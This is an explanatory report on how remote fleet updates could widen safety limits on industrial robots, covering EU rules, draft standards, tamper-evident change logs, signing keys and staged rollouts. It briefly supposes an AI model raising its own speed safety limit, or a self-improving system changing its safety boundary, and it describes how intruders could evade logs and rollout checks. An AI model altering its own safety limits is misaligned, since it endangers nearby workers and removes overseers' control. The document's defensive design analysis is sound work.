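The DJI case is only partly comparable to robots. DJI's geofence was closer to a map zone than to a limit in a certified safety controller, and each drone had a pilot who could still decide not to fly. DJI also set the zones itself, whereas an integrator sets a robot's limits after assessing its particular site. A robot maker that loosened those limits would be overriding someone else's safety decision. But a maker whose update channel can reach the settings has the technical means to do so, and might have a respectable reason, such as too many complaints about unnecessary stops.

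### CrowdStrike's faulty data file in 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

The file was data, not a program. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows and checks for suspicious behaviour, and the company frequently sends it small files that describe what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, the new file required the software to examine a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software had never tried to read it. This time it read past the end of the list and crashed,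 which also crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike checked such files before release, but the checking program was written on the wrong assumption that there would be 21 values. The company tested new versions of the software itself more thoroughly and released them gradually, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The data files went to all customers at once, and customers could not delay them. CrowdStrike has since added checks inside the software, sends data files out in stages and gives customers some control over when they receive them.

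Robot makers also separate programs from data. A safety configuration is a small data file, so a company may be tempted to treat a change to it as routine, even though it can do as much harm as a new program. CrowdStrike had to send its files quickly because attackers constantly change their methods. Few changes to safety settings are that urgent, so a robot maker has less excuse for weaker checks.

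But a robot fleet would probably fail differently. CrowdStrike's mistake was obvious within minutes because the computers stopped working, and many had to be repaired by hand. A robot's safety controller should keep the robot still if it can't read a file. ABB's controller can lock itself in a safe state after receiving an incompatible or badly built configuration, and it may then need a factory reset before it accepts another. A fleet that received such a file would stand idle, which is expensive but mostly safe. A correctly built file with a speed limit ten times too high would cause no error, and the robots would keep working.

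## Change logs and the rules of 2025 to 2027

When a wrong safety limit causes no error, a record of the change may be the only sign of the problem. So far, robot makers have decided what their robots record. From 20 January 2027, EU law will require new machinery to protect its safety software and settings and to keep evidence of changes to them. A revised robot standard and a draft European standard add detail. A cybersecurity law also requires manufacturers to provide security updates for years after a sale, which gives them another reason to keep a remote connection to every robot.

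### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and part 2 covers its integration into a working cell. ISO sells both parts, but the free preview of part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, contains the foreword, the list of clauses and some definitions. These show what the standard covers but not what most clauses require. The foreword lists cybersecurity among the main additions, "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". Part 1 has separate clauses on cybersecurity in the robot's design, cybersecurity in the instruction handbook, and setting the parameters of safety functions.

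All other public information about these requirements comes from secondary accounts. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) confirms that both parts now include cybersecurity. IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls, lists new sections in part 2 on cybersecurity and on local and remote control. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. Nelson Shea, who led the group that revised the standard and works for Universal Robots, expects ISO to withdraw the old edition in spring 2027. More safety functions probably mean more parameters to protect in each safety configuration.

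None of these accounts explains how a robot must protect its parameters. Part 1 does refer to ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related controls. That standard has long called for a dedicated configuration tool, protection against unauthorised changes (such as a password) and a way to confirm the values after transmission. FANUC's procedure follows this pattern. But a person can enter a password remotely, so a robot could probably meet these requirements and still accept new limits over a network.

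The standard also leaves out many robots that receive fleet updates. Part 1 excludes consumer products such as home robots, robots in places open to the public, and the hazards of a mobile platform's movement. It may therefore cover a humanoid's arms in a warehouse but not its walking.

ISO standards are voluntary. In the EU, a product that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, which is called the "presumption of conformity". The European version of part 1, which appeared in March 2025, is associated with the old Machinery Directive, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's standard. Manufacturers therefore cannot assume that it will satisfy the law that replaces the directive.

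### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), takes effect on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, confirmed the date in August. The regulation covers machinery that enters the EU market or is first used on or after that date. Most robots already at work will stay under the old rules.

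Under this law, the "manufacturer" is often the integrator. A robot arm sold without a task is only partly completed machinery. The integrator makes the finished machine by adding a gripper, a program and safeguards, and must assess its risks and declare that it conforms. A factory that builds a cell for its own use is also that cell's manufacturer. A transport robot that arrives ready to work is probably already a complete machine, which would make the robot maker its manufacturer.

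The Regulation's safety requirements are in Annex III. Under section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must also identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them "against accidental or intentional corruption". A speed limit that the risk assessment relies on would surely count as such data. The protection must be adequate, but the section does not define "adequate" or mention passwords or signatures.

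Section 1.1.9 also requires the machine to be able to show at all times which software it needs to operate safely. The machine must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software" and of changes to the software or its configuration. This evidence must cover a limit changed by an authorized technician as well as one changed by an intruder.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it. The limits of the safety functions must be "established as part of the risk assessment performed by the manufacturer". After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations".

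Read strictly, this rule is demanding. It covers a technician who raises a speed limit, because the Regulation counts anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains or repairs a machine as an operator. A robot cannot determine which speeds are dangerous at a particular site, so one practical solution would be for the integrator to set a maximum speed there that nobody could exceed without the integrator's approval.

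The rule also covers settings that the machine generates itself, including while it is learning. For example, an AI model could not be allowed to raise its own safety limit on speed to make its task easier if that might endanger someone. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within their defined task and movement space. If software performs their safety functions, they must also record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year.

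Section 1.2.1 requires a "tracing log" of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If an integrator loads safety software in March 2027 and nobody changes it again, the record can be deleted in March 2032, perhaps halfway through the robot's life. The log serves "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. It's unclear whether a site may also use it to investigate an accident, but the evidence required by section 1.1.9 has no such restriction.

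Neither section forbids remote changes to safety limits, so a manufacturer may build a fleet channel that can make them if it can show that the connection does not lead to a hazardous situation. How hard that is will depend largely on the standard that explains what "adequate" protection means.

### Draft standard EN 50742

That standard is EN 50742, which the European electrotechnical standards body, CENELEC, is writing to support section 1.1.9 and parts of section 1.2.1. CENELEC's draft of December 2025 was open for comments until late February 2026. *Draft standard prEN 50742*, from the machine-safety software company IBF Solutions, reported in October 2026 that a revised final draft had gone to a vote. The details below come from the December draft, so the final text may differ. Because the Regulation will soon apply, some manufacturers may have to design to a draft of the standard.

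The draft offers two routes. Under approach A, a manufacturer that does not use IEC 62443 assigns each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3. SRSL0 is for completely isolated systems and adds no requirements. The other levels depend on how easily an attack could succeed. The draft's guidance is to estimate this from the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the system's exposure. If only reversible injuries are possible, the manufacturer may sometimes choose a lower level.

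| | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Users and devices must authenticate, and changes need authorisation | The same | Each user or device has a unique identity, and changes need specific privileges |
| Checking stored settings | At start-up, for example with a checksum | At start-up and periodically | At start-up and periodically, by cryptographic means |
| Checking where new settings come from | Not required | At installation, for example with a digital signature | At installation, with a digital signature or equivalent |
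| Checking new values | Within defined boundaries | Also for format and meaning | Strictly, taking the context into account |

The draft gives an internet connection as an example of when to use SRSL3, so many robots with a fleet channel would probably need it. From SRSL2 upwards, a robot would have to verify the origin of "critical configuration data" when somebody installs it. This nearly requires signed safety configurations, which no robot maker appears to have documented publicly. The words "or equivalent" allow other methods, but not a CRC.

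Manufacturers may not lower the level by arguing that nobody would want to attack their robots. According to the draft, the assessment must ignore the probability of an attack because nobody can predict it.

Approach B is for manufacturers that already work with IEC 62443. They follow its rules for secure development and meet selected requirements, mostly at security level 2. That level includes checking where configuration data come from, so approach B generally rules out relying on checksums alone, which approach A permits at SRSL1.

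Under approach A, the machine must automatically log changes to safety parameters and safety software. Each record must include the type of change and something that shows the order of events, such as a time stamp, a running counter or the number of restarts. The log must also show if somebody deleted it. Records must last at least five years, resist tampering and be readable, and the manufacturer must explain how to interpret them. Where digital records are not reasonably practicable, a broken seal can serve as evidence.

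These minimum requirements leave out some of the most useful information. A record can identify a new safety configuration by its checksum alone, without the old and new values, and need not name the person who made the change. The log can also omit failed attempts, because the requirements cover only actual changes. Approach B requires more, because audit records under IEC 62443 include the time, result and source (such as a user account) of each event, though not necessarily the old and new values.

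Current robots may not meet even the draft's minimum. A FANUC controller keeps three reports by default, so a site that made four changes within five years would lose the oldest report unless somebody had saved a copy elsewhere.

The draft covers a robot's interface to a fleet server but not the server itself or the role of the user. A robot could therefore meet the standard even if the manufacturer let dozens of employees use the account that sends safety settings. Each file would have a valid signature, and the robot would log each change correctly.

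### Security updates and AI requirements

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of October 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network, including robots. Its main requirements apply to products that enter the EU market from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally free of charge, for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must also protect the product's configuration against changes the user has not authorised.

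Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These rules also cover products that were already on the market when the duty took effect.

The Act makes it harder to sell a connected robot with no practical way to update it, but it doesn't require the update channel to carry safety limits. It helps keep safety limits separate from security updates by requiring manufacturers to deliver those updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A site could therefore fix a flaw like CVE-2026-8153 without accepting new robot behaviour. Automatic installation is the default for some products, but the Act's introductory text makes an exception for industrial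 settings where an update could disrupt operations.

The European Union's AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, through legal acts that apply by 2 August 2028.

### What makes a change log useful

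A useful log entry contains the old and new values, the time of the change, the account that made it, and the version number of the safety configuration. A reader can compare the two values to see whether the change loosened a limit. The version number links the entry to a validation report, so the site can check whether anyone tested the new settings.

Entries also need protection, because an intruder who widens a limit has a reason to erase the evidence. One method is to chain them by hashing each entry together with the previous entry's hash, so that every hash depends on the whole log up to that point.

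The sample log below uses a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Each line's check value is the remainder when 7 times the previous check value, plus the new speed limit, is divided by 97. The first line uses 0 as the previous value. A real log would use a cryptographic hash that covered every field.

| Version | Time | Account | Speed limit, old → new (mm/s) | Check value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
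| 1 | 2 March 2027, 09:10 | Integrator | 1,500 → 250 | 56 |
| 2 | 14 April 2027, 15:32 | Integrator | 250 → 400 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 June 2027, 02:17 | Remote support | 400 → 1,500 | 60 |
| 4 | 9 June 2027, 06:05 | Site technician | 1,500 → 400 | 44 |

For version 3, the calculation is 7 × 16 + 1,500 = 1,612, which leaves a remainder of 60. Suppose an intruder later changes the 1,500 in that line to 450 to make it look harmless. The line should now have a check value of 77, so the stored 60 reveals the edit. The intruder can replace 60 with 77, but then the last line's check value should be 66 instead of 44. Replacing the 44 too makes the whole log consistent again.

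This is why the log needs a copy away from the robot. If the site's own server received the value 44 on the morning of 9 June, the rewritten log, which ends in 66, will not match it. The copy also reveals missing entries. If an intruder deletes the last two lines, the remaining check values are still correct, and only the copy shows that the log once had four lines. The server must accept new entries from the robot without letting the robot alter old ones. Otherwise, an intruder on the robot could rewrite both logs.

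If the log is genuine, it shows that the limit stood at 1,500 mm/s for 3 hours and 48 minutes, and that somebody set it through the remote support account. The site cannot tell from the log who that was, since someone may have stolen the account's password, or whether the arm ever moved faster than 400 mm/s or anybody was standing nearby.

A log that met only the draft's minimum for approach A would contain much less. The third entry might show a running number, the new checksum and the fact that the safety parameters had changed. To discover that the speed limit had almost quadrupled, the site would need an archived copy of the safety configuration for each checksum.

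Even the best log cannot prevent a change. At 02:17, the safety controller accepted the new limit, and the log recorded it. The robot could then have injured someone at 02:18, even though the log was accurate. The wrong limit stayed in place until somebody read the log and acted. An automatic alert could have shortened the delay to a few minutes if someone was awake to respond.

A manufacturer could have the safety controller reject a new configuration until the site's server confirms that it has logged the change. That would prevent secret changes, but the server would still log a dangerous value without checking whether it was safe. It would also make robots with poor network connections harder to maintain.

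The safety controller should create each log entry when it accepts new settings. If the main controller writes the log instead, an intruder there can change a limit without recording it, and the chain will remain intact because it never contained the entry. The safety controller also needs a trustworthy clock or counter, since an intruder who can reset the time can make a night-time change appear to have happened during a scheduled maintenance visit.

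### When a remote change makes someone the manufacturer

A log can help establish who changed a limit. That person or company takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change is a "substantial modification". The European Union defines this as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Addressing that hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

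A remote change can qualify, since the definition includes changes made by digital means. Suppose a factory raises an arm's speed limit from 250 to 1,500 mm/s over the network. The integrator designed the cell for slow work beside people and did not foresee the higher speed. If the cell now needs a fence with a gate switch connected to the safety controller, the change appears to meet every condition. Leaving out the fence presumably would not exempt the factory, because the test is whether the new risk requires one.

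Other dangerous changes may not count as substantial modifications. If the same cell already has a scanner with enough range, the integrator might handle the higher speed by enlarging the protective field. That adds no new guard or device, so the change probably doesn't qualify, even though people could be hurt if nobody enlarges the field. The definition gives no worked examples, so the outcomes below are likely readings, not settled law.

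| Remote change | Substantial modification? | Who has the manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| A site raises a limit within a range that the integrator foresaw and documented | No | The integrator, as before |
| A site raises a limit beyond that range, and the cell needs a new interlocked fence | Probably | The site |
| A site raises a limit beyond that range, and a larger field on the existing scanner is enough | Probably not | The integrator, as before |
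| An arm maker sends wider limits to a cell that an integrator built, and the cell needs a new interlocked fence | Probably | The arm maker |
| A maker of complete transport robots sends its own robots a less restrictive configuration | Depends on what "planned" means | The robot maker |

In the last case, if "foreseen or planned" refers to the manufacturer's plans when it sold the robot, an update it devised three years later could be a substantial modification. If the phrase covers anything the manufacturer decides to do, its own updates can never qualify. Either way, the manufacturer remains responsible. Under the Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if the machine presents a risk.

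Whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine counts as its manufacturer. They must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents, declare on their "sole responsibility" that the machine conforms, affix the CE marking and keep the documents for ten years. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a larger assembly, the duties apply only to that machine. People who modify their own machines for non-professional use are exempt, so the owner of a home robot would not become its manufacturer by changing a setting.

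Distributors and importers face a stricter rule. They take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product already on the market in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new guard. This could matter a great deal, because many firms that sell robots also support them remotely. But the Regulation doesn't make clear whether the rule still applies once the robot is working at a customer's site.

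It can also be hard to tell who "carries out" a modification made remotely. A factory may ask for a higher limit, a support company's technician may enter it, and the robot maker's server may deliver it. The technician's employer seems the most natural answer, but the factory could also qualify if it made the decision and the technician only followed instructions. A support contract can specify who may approve a higher limit and who must assess and test it, but it does not bind the authorities. If the log records only a shared support account, it may not show which company made the change.

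## Whether one update could widen the limits on every robot

Contracts and logs help to settle who answers for a wider limit, but by then the robots are already using it. One update can widen the limits on an entire fleet if all of these conditions hold:

1. The fleet channel can deliver safety settings or firmware for the safety controller.
2. The credentials that authorise AI model updates also authorise those safety files.
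3. The robots activate the files without local confirmation.
4. No fixed ceiling in the robots rejects the new values.
5. No check stops the rollout in time.

The update can widen the limits on the whole fleet only if all five conditions hold. These conditions are not independent. A maker decides most of them when it designs a robot, so they tend to hold for every robot of that model or for none. Shared credentials are also a matter of degree, since an employee with separate accounts for models and safety files can do as much as someone whose single account covers both.

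### The conditions in each channel design

| Condition | Channel has no access to safety settings | Channel delivers, a person at the robot confirms | Fully remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel can deliver safety files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model credentials also cover them | Does not arise | Depends on the maker | Depends on the maker |
| Robots activate them without local confirmation | Does not arise | No | Yes |
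| No fixed ceiling rejects the values | Does not arise | Depends on the robot | Depends on the robot |
| No check stops the rollout in time | Does not arise | Depends on the people confirming | Depends on the rollout |

If the update channel cannot change the safety settings or the safety firmware, an update can at worst make the robots use more of the speed and force that their limits already allow.

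With local confirmation, a wider limit spreads only as fast as people approve it, but that can still be fast. If a fleet has ten robots at each of 100 sites, and one person at each site spends two minutes on each robot, all 1,000 robots could have the new limits in 20 minutes. Confirmation helps only if the people confirming read the values and sometimes refuse.

If every step of a change can be done remotely, only separate credentials, a ceiling or a check on the rollout can protect the fleet. Public documents do not show that all five conditions hold for any of the products discussed earlier. ABB lets an authorised user load and activate new limits from a PC, but does not appear to describe a way to do this for a whole fleet at once.

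### Intruders, insiders, mistakes and decisions

An intruder might break into the update server or steal the credentials of one of its users. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how one company left what appeared to be its whole active fleet open to remote takeover. A researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could also access 13 million conversations between people and the robots. The case shows that a weakness in a maker's shared systems can expose every robot at once, although these were not industrial arms and it does not show that anyone could have changed a certified safety limit. *SoK* (2025), a review of security research on humanoid robots, warns that a compromised update process could silently install altered firmware on whole fleets, and that changed joint limits might not trigger any alarm.

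An insider already has a valid account and may know which checks the company runs and when nobody is monitoring them. The robot can't distinguish an insider's update from any other.

An update could widen the limits by mistake, for example if an engineer attached the configuration for fenced arms to a release for all arms. Feng and colleagues describe the update channel as the boundary where remote files become trusted control logic, and note that incompatible versions and configuration errors can cross it as easily as malicious files. Mistakes are the easiest of these problems to catch because nobody is trying to hide them.

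The maker may also loosen the limits on purpose, as DJI did with its no-fly zones. Its internal checks will not stop the change, because it controls the keys, the approvals and the rollout. Only defences outside its control still work, such as confirmation by the site's own staff or a ceiling that no update can raise.

### Separate keys for models and safety settings

A maker might release a new AI model every two weeks and a new safety configuration once a year. If one key signs both, the maker uses it about 27 times a year, so it probably has to stay close to the build servers. If safety files have their own key, the maker can keep it in a safe for most of the year. Someone who steals the model key can then send the robots a bad model, but the safety controller will reject any settings signed with that key.

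Feng and colleagues also argue that a model update should carry no authority to act and should require explicit authorisation. This becomes more important if an automated system trains and releases models without a person approving each one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that improve their own software, lists "who may change the safety boundary" among the questions that recur when such a system revises itself. With separate keys, the training system cannot change the boundary, because it never holds the key that the safety controller accepts.

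Existing update systems can treat program files and data files differently. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, separates updates that contain programs from transfers of data such as maps and configuration files. It also notes that many cheap drones lack the hardware for strong verification, and the same may be true of cheap robots.

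Two keys on the same server provide little separation, because an intruder there can use both. The same applies if one administrator can reset both accounts. To separate the keys, a maker has to give them to different people and store them in different places.

### Approval by several key holders

The Update Framework is an open specification for securing software updates. Its developers began work in 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The specification assumes that somebody will eventually steal a key and tries to limit the damage. It divides the authority to sign among four roles:

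| Role | What it signs | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that devices trust for each role, and how many of them must sign | An intruder adding a key of their own |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the files that devices may install | Devices installing an altered file |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current file lists | An intruder combining lists from different releases |
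| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the newest | An intruder hiding a new release by repeating an old one |

The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it constantly. An intruder who steals it gains little, because they cannot use it to approve a file. The specification does not allow online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install, and it recommends keeping the root keys offline.

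Each role can have several keys and a threshold, the number of them that must sign. Suppose that an intruder has a 1% chance of stealing any particular key in a given year. With one key, the risk is 1%. With four keys and a threshold of three, the intruder needs at least three of them, and the probability is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about one in 250,000. This assumes that the thefts are independent. If all four people keep their keys on the same model of laptop with the same flaw, the real risk could be close to 1% again.

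The targets role can also trust another role with only certain files, such as those whose names begin with "models/". A robot maker could use this to have separate keys for models and safety settings. But whoever holds the targets keys can withdraw that trust or give it to someone else, so those keys need at least as much protection as the safety key. If an intruder obtains enough root keys, The Update Framework advises assuming that the affected machines have been taken over, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

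Device makers can buy systems of this kind. Foundries.io provides update services for connected devices, and its *Offline Factory TUF Keys* explains how a customer's administrator can create an offline signing key and store it wherever they choose. The number of signatures required for production updates is set separately from the number for test builds.

### Two servers that must agree

Uptane adapts the same roles to road vehicles, which, like robots, contain many small computers. The vehicle maker runs two servers, the image repository and the Director. On the image repository, people sign a list of every approved file, preferably with offline keys. The Director is mostly automated. It keeps an inventory of vehicles and uses online keys to sign instructions for what each one should install. Before installing a file, the vehicle's main update computer checks that both servers list the same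 details for it, including its length and hashes.

Uptane suggests requiring five of eight administrators to sign changes to the root keys, and three of four key holders to approve files on the image repository. The Director's online roles can have one key each, because an intruder who controls the server could also use any extra keys on it.

An intruder who takes over only the Director therefore can't install a file of their own. They can still choose among approved files, which is a serious gap for safety settings. The approved list can name the model of computer that a file suits, but the Director supplies the serial number of the individual machine. An intruder could send one robot arm in a fleet a configuration approved for another, and the two servers' records of the file would match. To prevent this, the serial number has to be in the part of the configuration that people sign offline.

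Uptane also allows a slow computer to check only the Director's signature. A safety controller should not use this shortcut, even if its processor is small, because an intruder with the Director's signing key could then send it any file.

Requiring several approvers makes it harder for an intruder or a single insider to act alone, but it does less to prevent mistakes. If the approvers see only a file name and a hash, all of them may sign a mistyped limit. They need a list of old and new values, and preferably a test result. Uptane does not cover attacks on the maker's build system, so malicious content added before signing can also get through.

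Requiring approval from several of the maker's employees does not help if the maker itself has decided to loosen the limits. To prevent that, the site must also have to sign the update. Uptane supports files that need signatures from more than one role, but the maker could later remove the site's role from the list. A separate repository run by the site, which Uptane also permits, would be stronger. In Uptane, each vehicle has a map showing which repositories must approve which files, and a robot's map could require the site's approval for safety files. This would work only if the maker could not change the map through its own updates.

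### A rule that remote changes may only tighten limits

A safety controller could compare each new value with the current one and refuse any remote change that widens a limit. This rule would apply no matter who sent the file or why, so it would cover intruders, insiders, mistakes and the maker's own decisions. It would be simple to apply to a single number such as maximum speed.

Many safety settings are harder to compare as tighter or looser. If a remote user moves a forbidden zone half a metre to the left, the robot loses space on one side and gains it on the other. The rule should accept a new forbidden zone only if it covers all of the old one. Assigning an input signal to a safety function is neither tighter nor looser, so those changes would still need a person at the robot.

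Some updates can loosen a limit without changing its value. Suppose an arm swings about its base with its wrist 0.8 m from the axis and a tool reaching 0.2 m further. With a limit of 250 mm/s at the tool's tip, the arm can turn at 0.25 radians per second. If an update deletes the tool from the configuration, the safety controller applies the limit at the wrist instead and allows 0.31 radians per second, so the tip can move at about 310 mm/s. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a related problem in AI models. An update can shift the scale in which a model expresses its actions, so anyone who set a bound in the old scale has to check it again.

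The rule also needs a reference value to compare each new limit with. If the controller uses the current setting, remote changes can only lower limits. A maker that mistakenly set 1,000 robots to 25 mm/s instead of 250 mm/s would have to send a technician to each one. Comparing with the last value that somebody validated at the site would be more practical. Remote users could then lower a limit and raise it again, but never above the validated value. However, an intruder could also undo an emergency reduction and restore a limit that the maker has since found to be dangerous.

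Tighter settings can also create hazards. Suppose a transport robot carries a box held in place only by friction, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The box slides if the robot brakes harder than 0.3 × 9.8, or about 2.9 m/s². The robot normally brakes at 1 m/s², but its safety stop brakes at 4 m/s². If someone lowers the speed limit from 1.5 to 1 m/s and the navigation software doesn't account for the change, the robot accelerates past 1 m/s on its next trip and the safety controller stops it. The box then slides forwards and may fall on someone. A larger protective field can cause the same problem by triggering more stops. An arm with a vacuum gripper may drop its load if a stop also cuts the vacuum, and transport robots that halt in a hospital corridor can block the path of a bed.

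A safety controller should therefore wait until the robot is standing still before applying any new limit, even a tighter one, and the main controller should plan its movements around the new value. The site still has to test the new limit with the loads the robot actually carries.

### Fixed ceilings

A ceiling is a value that no update can exceed. It might come from the gearing of a motor, a mechanical stop, a set of switches inside the cabinet or a memory chip that can be written only once. A limit that exists only in the safety controller's firmware is not a ceiling if a fleet update can replace that firmware.

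The maker can build the same speed ceiling into every robot of a model, but the ceiling has to be high enough for the fastest legitimate use. Hyundai's arm accepts tool speeds of up to 5 m/s, so a ceiling at that value would let an update raise a 0.25 m/s limit twentyfold. The integrator can set a much lower ceiling at each site, but this would probably still leave some room for an update to raise the limit. In the earlier stopping example, an arm limited to 0.25 m/s needs about 0.07 m to stop. If the site's ceiling is 1 m/s, an update could increase that distance to 0.45 m.

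Ceilings work best for speed, force and joint range, where one number describes the danger. They cannot prevent somebody from moving a zone boundary or muting a scanner in the wrong aisle. They also make legitimate changes take more work. If a site moves an arm behind a fence and wants it to run faster, a technician has to open the cabinet and, if the ceiling is stored in write-once memory, may have to replace a part.

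### Local confirmation and independent comparison

Local confirmation prevents anyone from changing the settings by remote access alone, provided the safety controller reads the confirmation from a switch wired directly to it. But someone who has to approve 40 robots before the morning shift may press the button 40 times without reading the screen. The manufacturer can make this less likely by displaying only the values that changed and marking those that became wider.

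If the purpose of confirmation is to give the site a veto, it has to come from someone the site has chosen. A technician from the maker will probably approve the maker's own change.

A site can also check regularly whether each robot still has the settings the site validated. A robot maker could adapt a mechanism from Uptane, in which every computer in a vehicle signs a report of its installed file. The report includes the file's hashes and a number or counter that prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The Director compares these reports with its inventory. For a robot, the safety controller would send the report and include a hash of the active safety configuration.

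However, the Director also sends the updates, so an intruder there could send a wide limit and then hide the report about it. A robot fleet therefore needs a separate server for the comparison, preferably one the site controls. That server should change its record only after somebody has validated the new settings on the robot. If it copies each new configuration from the update server, it will treat every change as correct. Uptane also warns that an intruder who steals a computer's signing key can send false reports.

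Comparison detects a change only after it has happened. If the server checks every five minutes, a robot could run with a wrong limit for almost that long. The site also has to decide what to do when the values don't match. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) says that cloud services often keep running when an update has only partly succeeded, because an outage would be worse. It argues that robots should do the opposite and return to the state in the audited record after any failure. For safety settings, a sensible version would be to bring the robot to a controlled stop, restore the validated configuration and let a person restart it.

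### Staged rollout

A staged rollout limits how many robots receive a bad update before somebody notices. Suppose a maker updates 1,000 robots in four stages, a day apart:

| Hours after release | Cumulative share | Robots with the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 24 | 10% | 100 |
| 48 | 50% | 500 |
| 72 | 100% | 1,000 |

If somebody finds a fault after 30 hours and stops the rollout, 100 of the 1,000 robots have the update. Those robots have run with the fault for 840 robot-hours (10 robots for 30 hours and another 90 for six), compared with 30,000 if the maker had updated the whole fleet at once.

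This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of staging, because a fault usually shows up sooner when more robots have it. Suppose the first sign appears after 500 robot-hours of exposure. That takes half an hour if all 1,000 robots are updated at once and almost 27 hours in the staged rollout. Exposure is the same up to that point, but if staff then need two hours to understand the problem and stop the robots, the full fleet adds 2,000 robot-hours and the staged fleet only 200.

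A robot with too high a speed limit keeps working, so the first sign of the fault might be an injury. The maker therefore has to look for the fault during the first stage, for example by comparing the safety settings on all ten robots with their validated records, which should take minutes.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems in physical machines, recommends four steps for releasing an update. The maker first runs the new version without letting it move anything, then releases it to a small group of robots or a restricted area. It compares the results with those of the old version, then either continues the rollout or automatically reverts, according to thresholds set in advance. In the survey's example, a camera update leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but increases a critical delay from 72 to 128 milliseconds, above the maximum of 100. The survey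 recommends restricting the robot's movement, freezing the rollout and restoring the last validated combination of firmware, model and calibration, without waiting for a collision.

Some of these comparisons could make a widened safety limit look like an improvement. The robots may finish tasks faster, stop less often and need less help, which would improve their results on success and interventions. The survey also lists unsafe actions, but a count of those may stay at zero if nobody walks past the robots during the trial. A rise in productivity or a sudden drop in safety stops should be a reason to check the settings before continuing.

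The choice of robots for the first stage can also hide a problem. If 5% of the fleet works beside people and the maker picks ten robots at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of them works beside people. A wide limit would then look harmless. The maker could deliberately include robots that work near people, but that would expose those people to an untested change. Uptane recommends testing on reserved vehicles before a general release, and a robot maker could likewise keep test robots in setups that reproduce the main types of site.

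There is still little research on staged updates for robots. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) presents a method for checking new robot abilities before installation, but tests it only in simulation. The paper does not yet cover staged rollouts across many robots, or how to quarantine a bad update across a fleet.

An intruder who controls the server that sets the rollout stages can bypass them. The server might store the current stage as a single number, such as 1%, and offer the update to that share of the fleet. If the intruder changes the number to 100%, all 1,000 robots download the update the next time they check for one. The intruder can also leave "1%" on the operators' screen. The rollout finishes on the first morning, so stopping it after 30 hours would be too late. Under Uptane, the Director decides which vehicles receive an approved file, so an intruder who took over the Director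 could skip the stages in the same way.

The maker can keep an intruder from changing the stages by signing a separate file offline for each one. The first file lists ten robots by serial number, and all the others refuse it. Staff check those ten and then sign a second file for the next 90. An intruder on the server can delay the files but can't make unlisted robots accept them. The maker has to bring its key holders together four times instead of once, which is tolerable for a yearly safety update but probably not for a model that changes every two weeks.

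When a setting is already hurting people, staff will want a way to skip the stages, but an intruder or insider will look for the same shortcut. One compromise is to let urgent updates skip the stages only if they tighten limits.

### The argument for remote changes

A ban on remote changes can increase risk by delaying safety fixes. Suppose a maker discovers that a standard protective field is too short on 1,000 robots at 200 sites. If technicians can visit ten sites per working day, they need 20 working days, and the average robot runs with the dangerous setting for about two weeks. A remote update could reach every connected robot within an hour. Even the three-day staged rollout would cut the average wait to about 2.4 days. The ban would be partly responsible for any injuries during the extra time.

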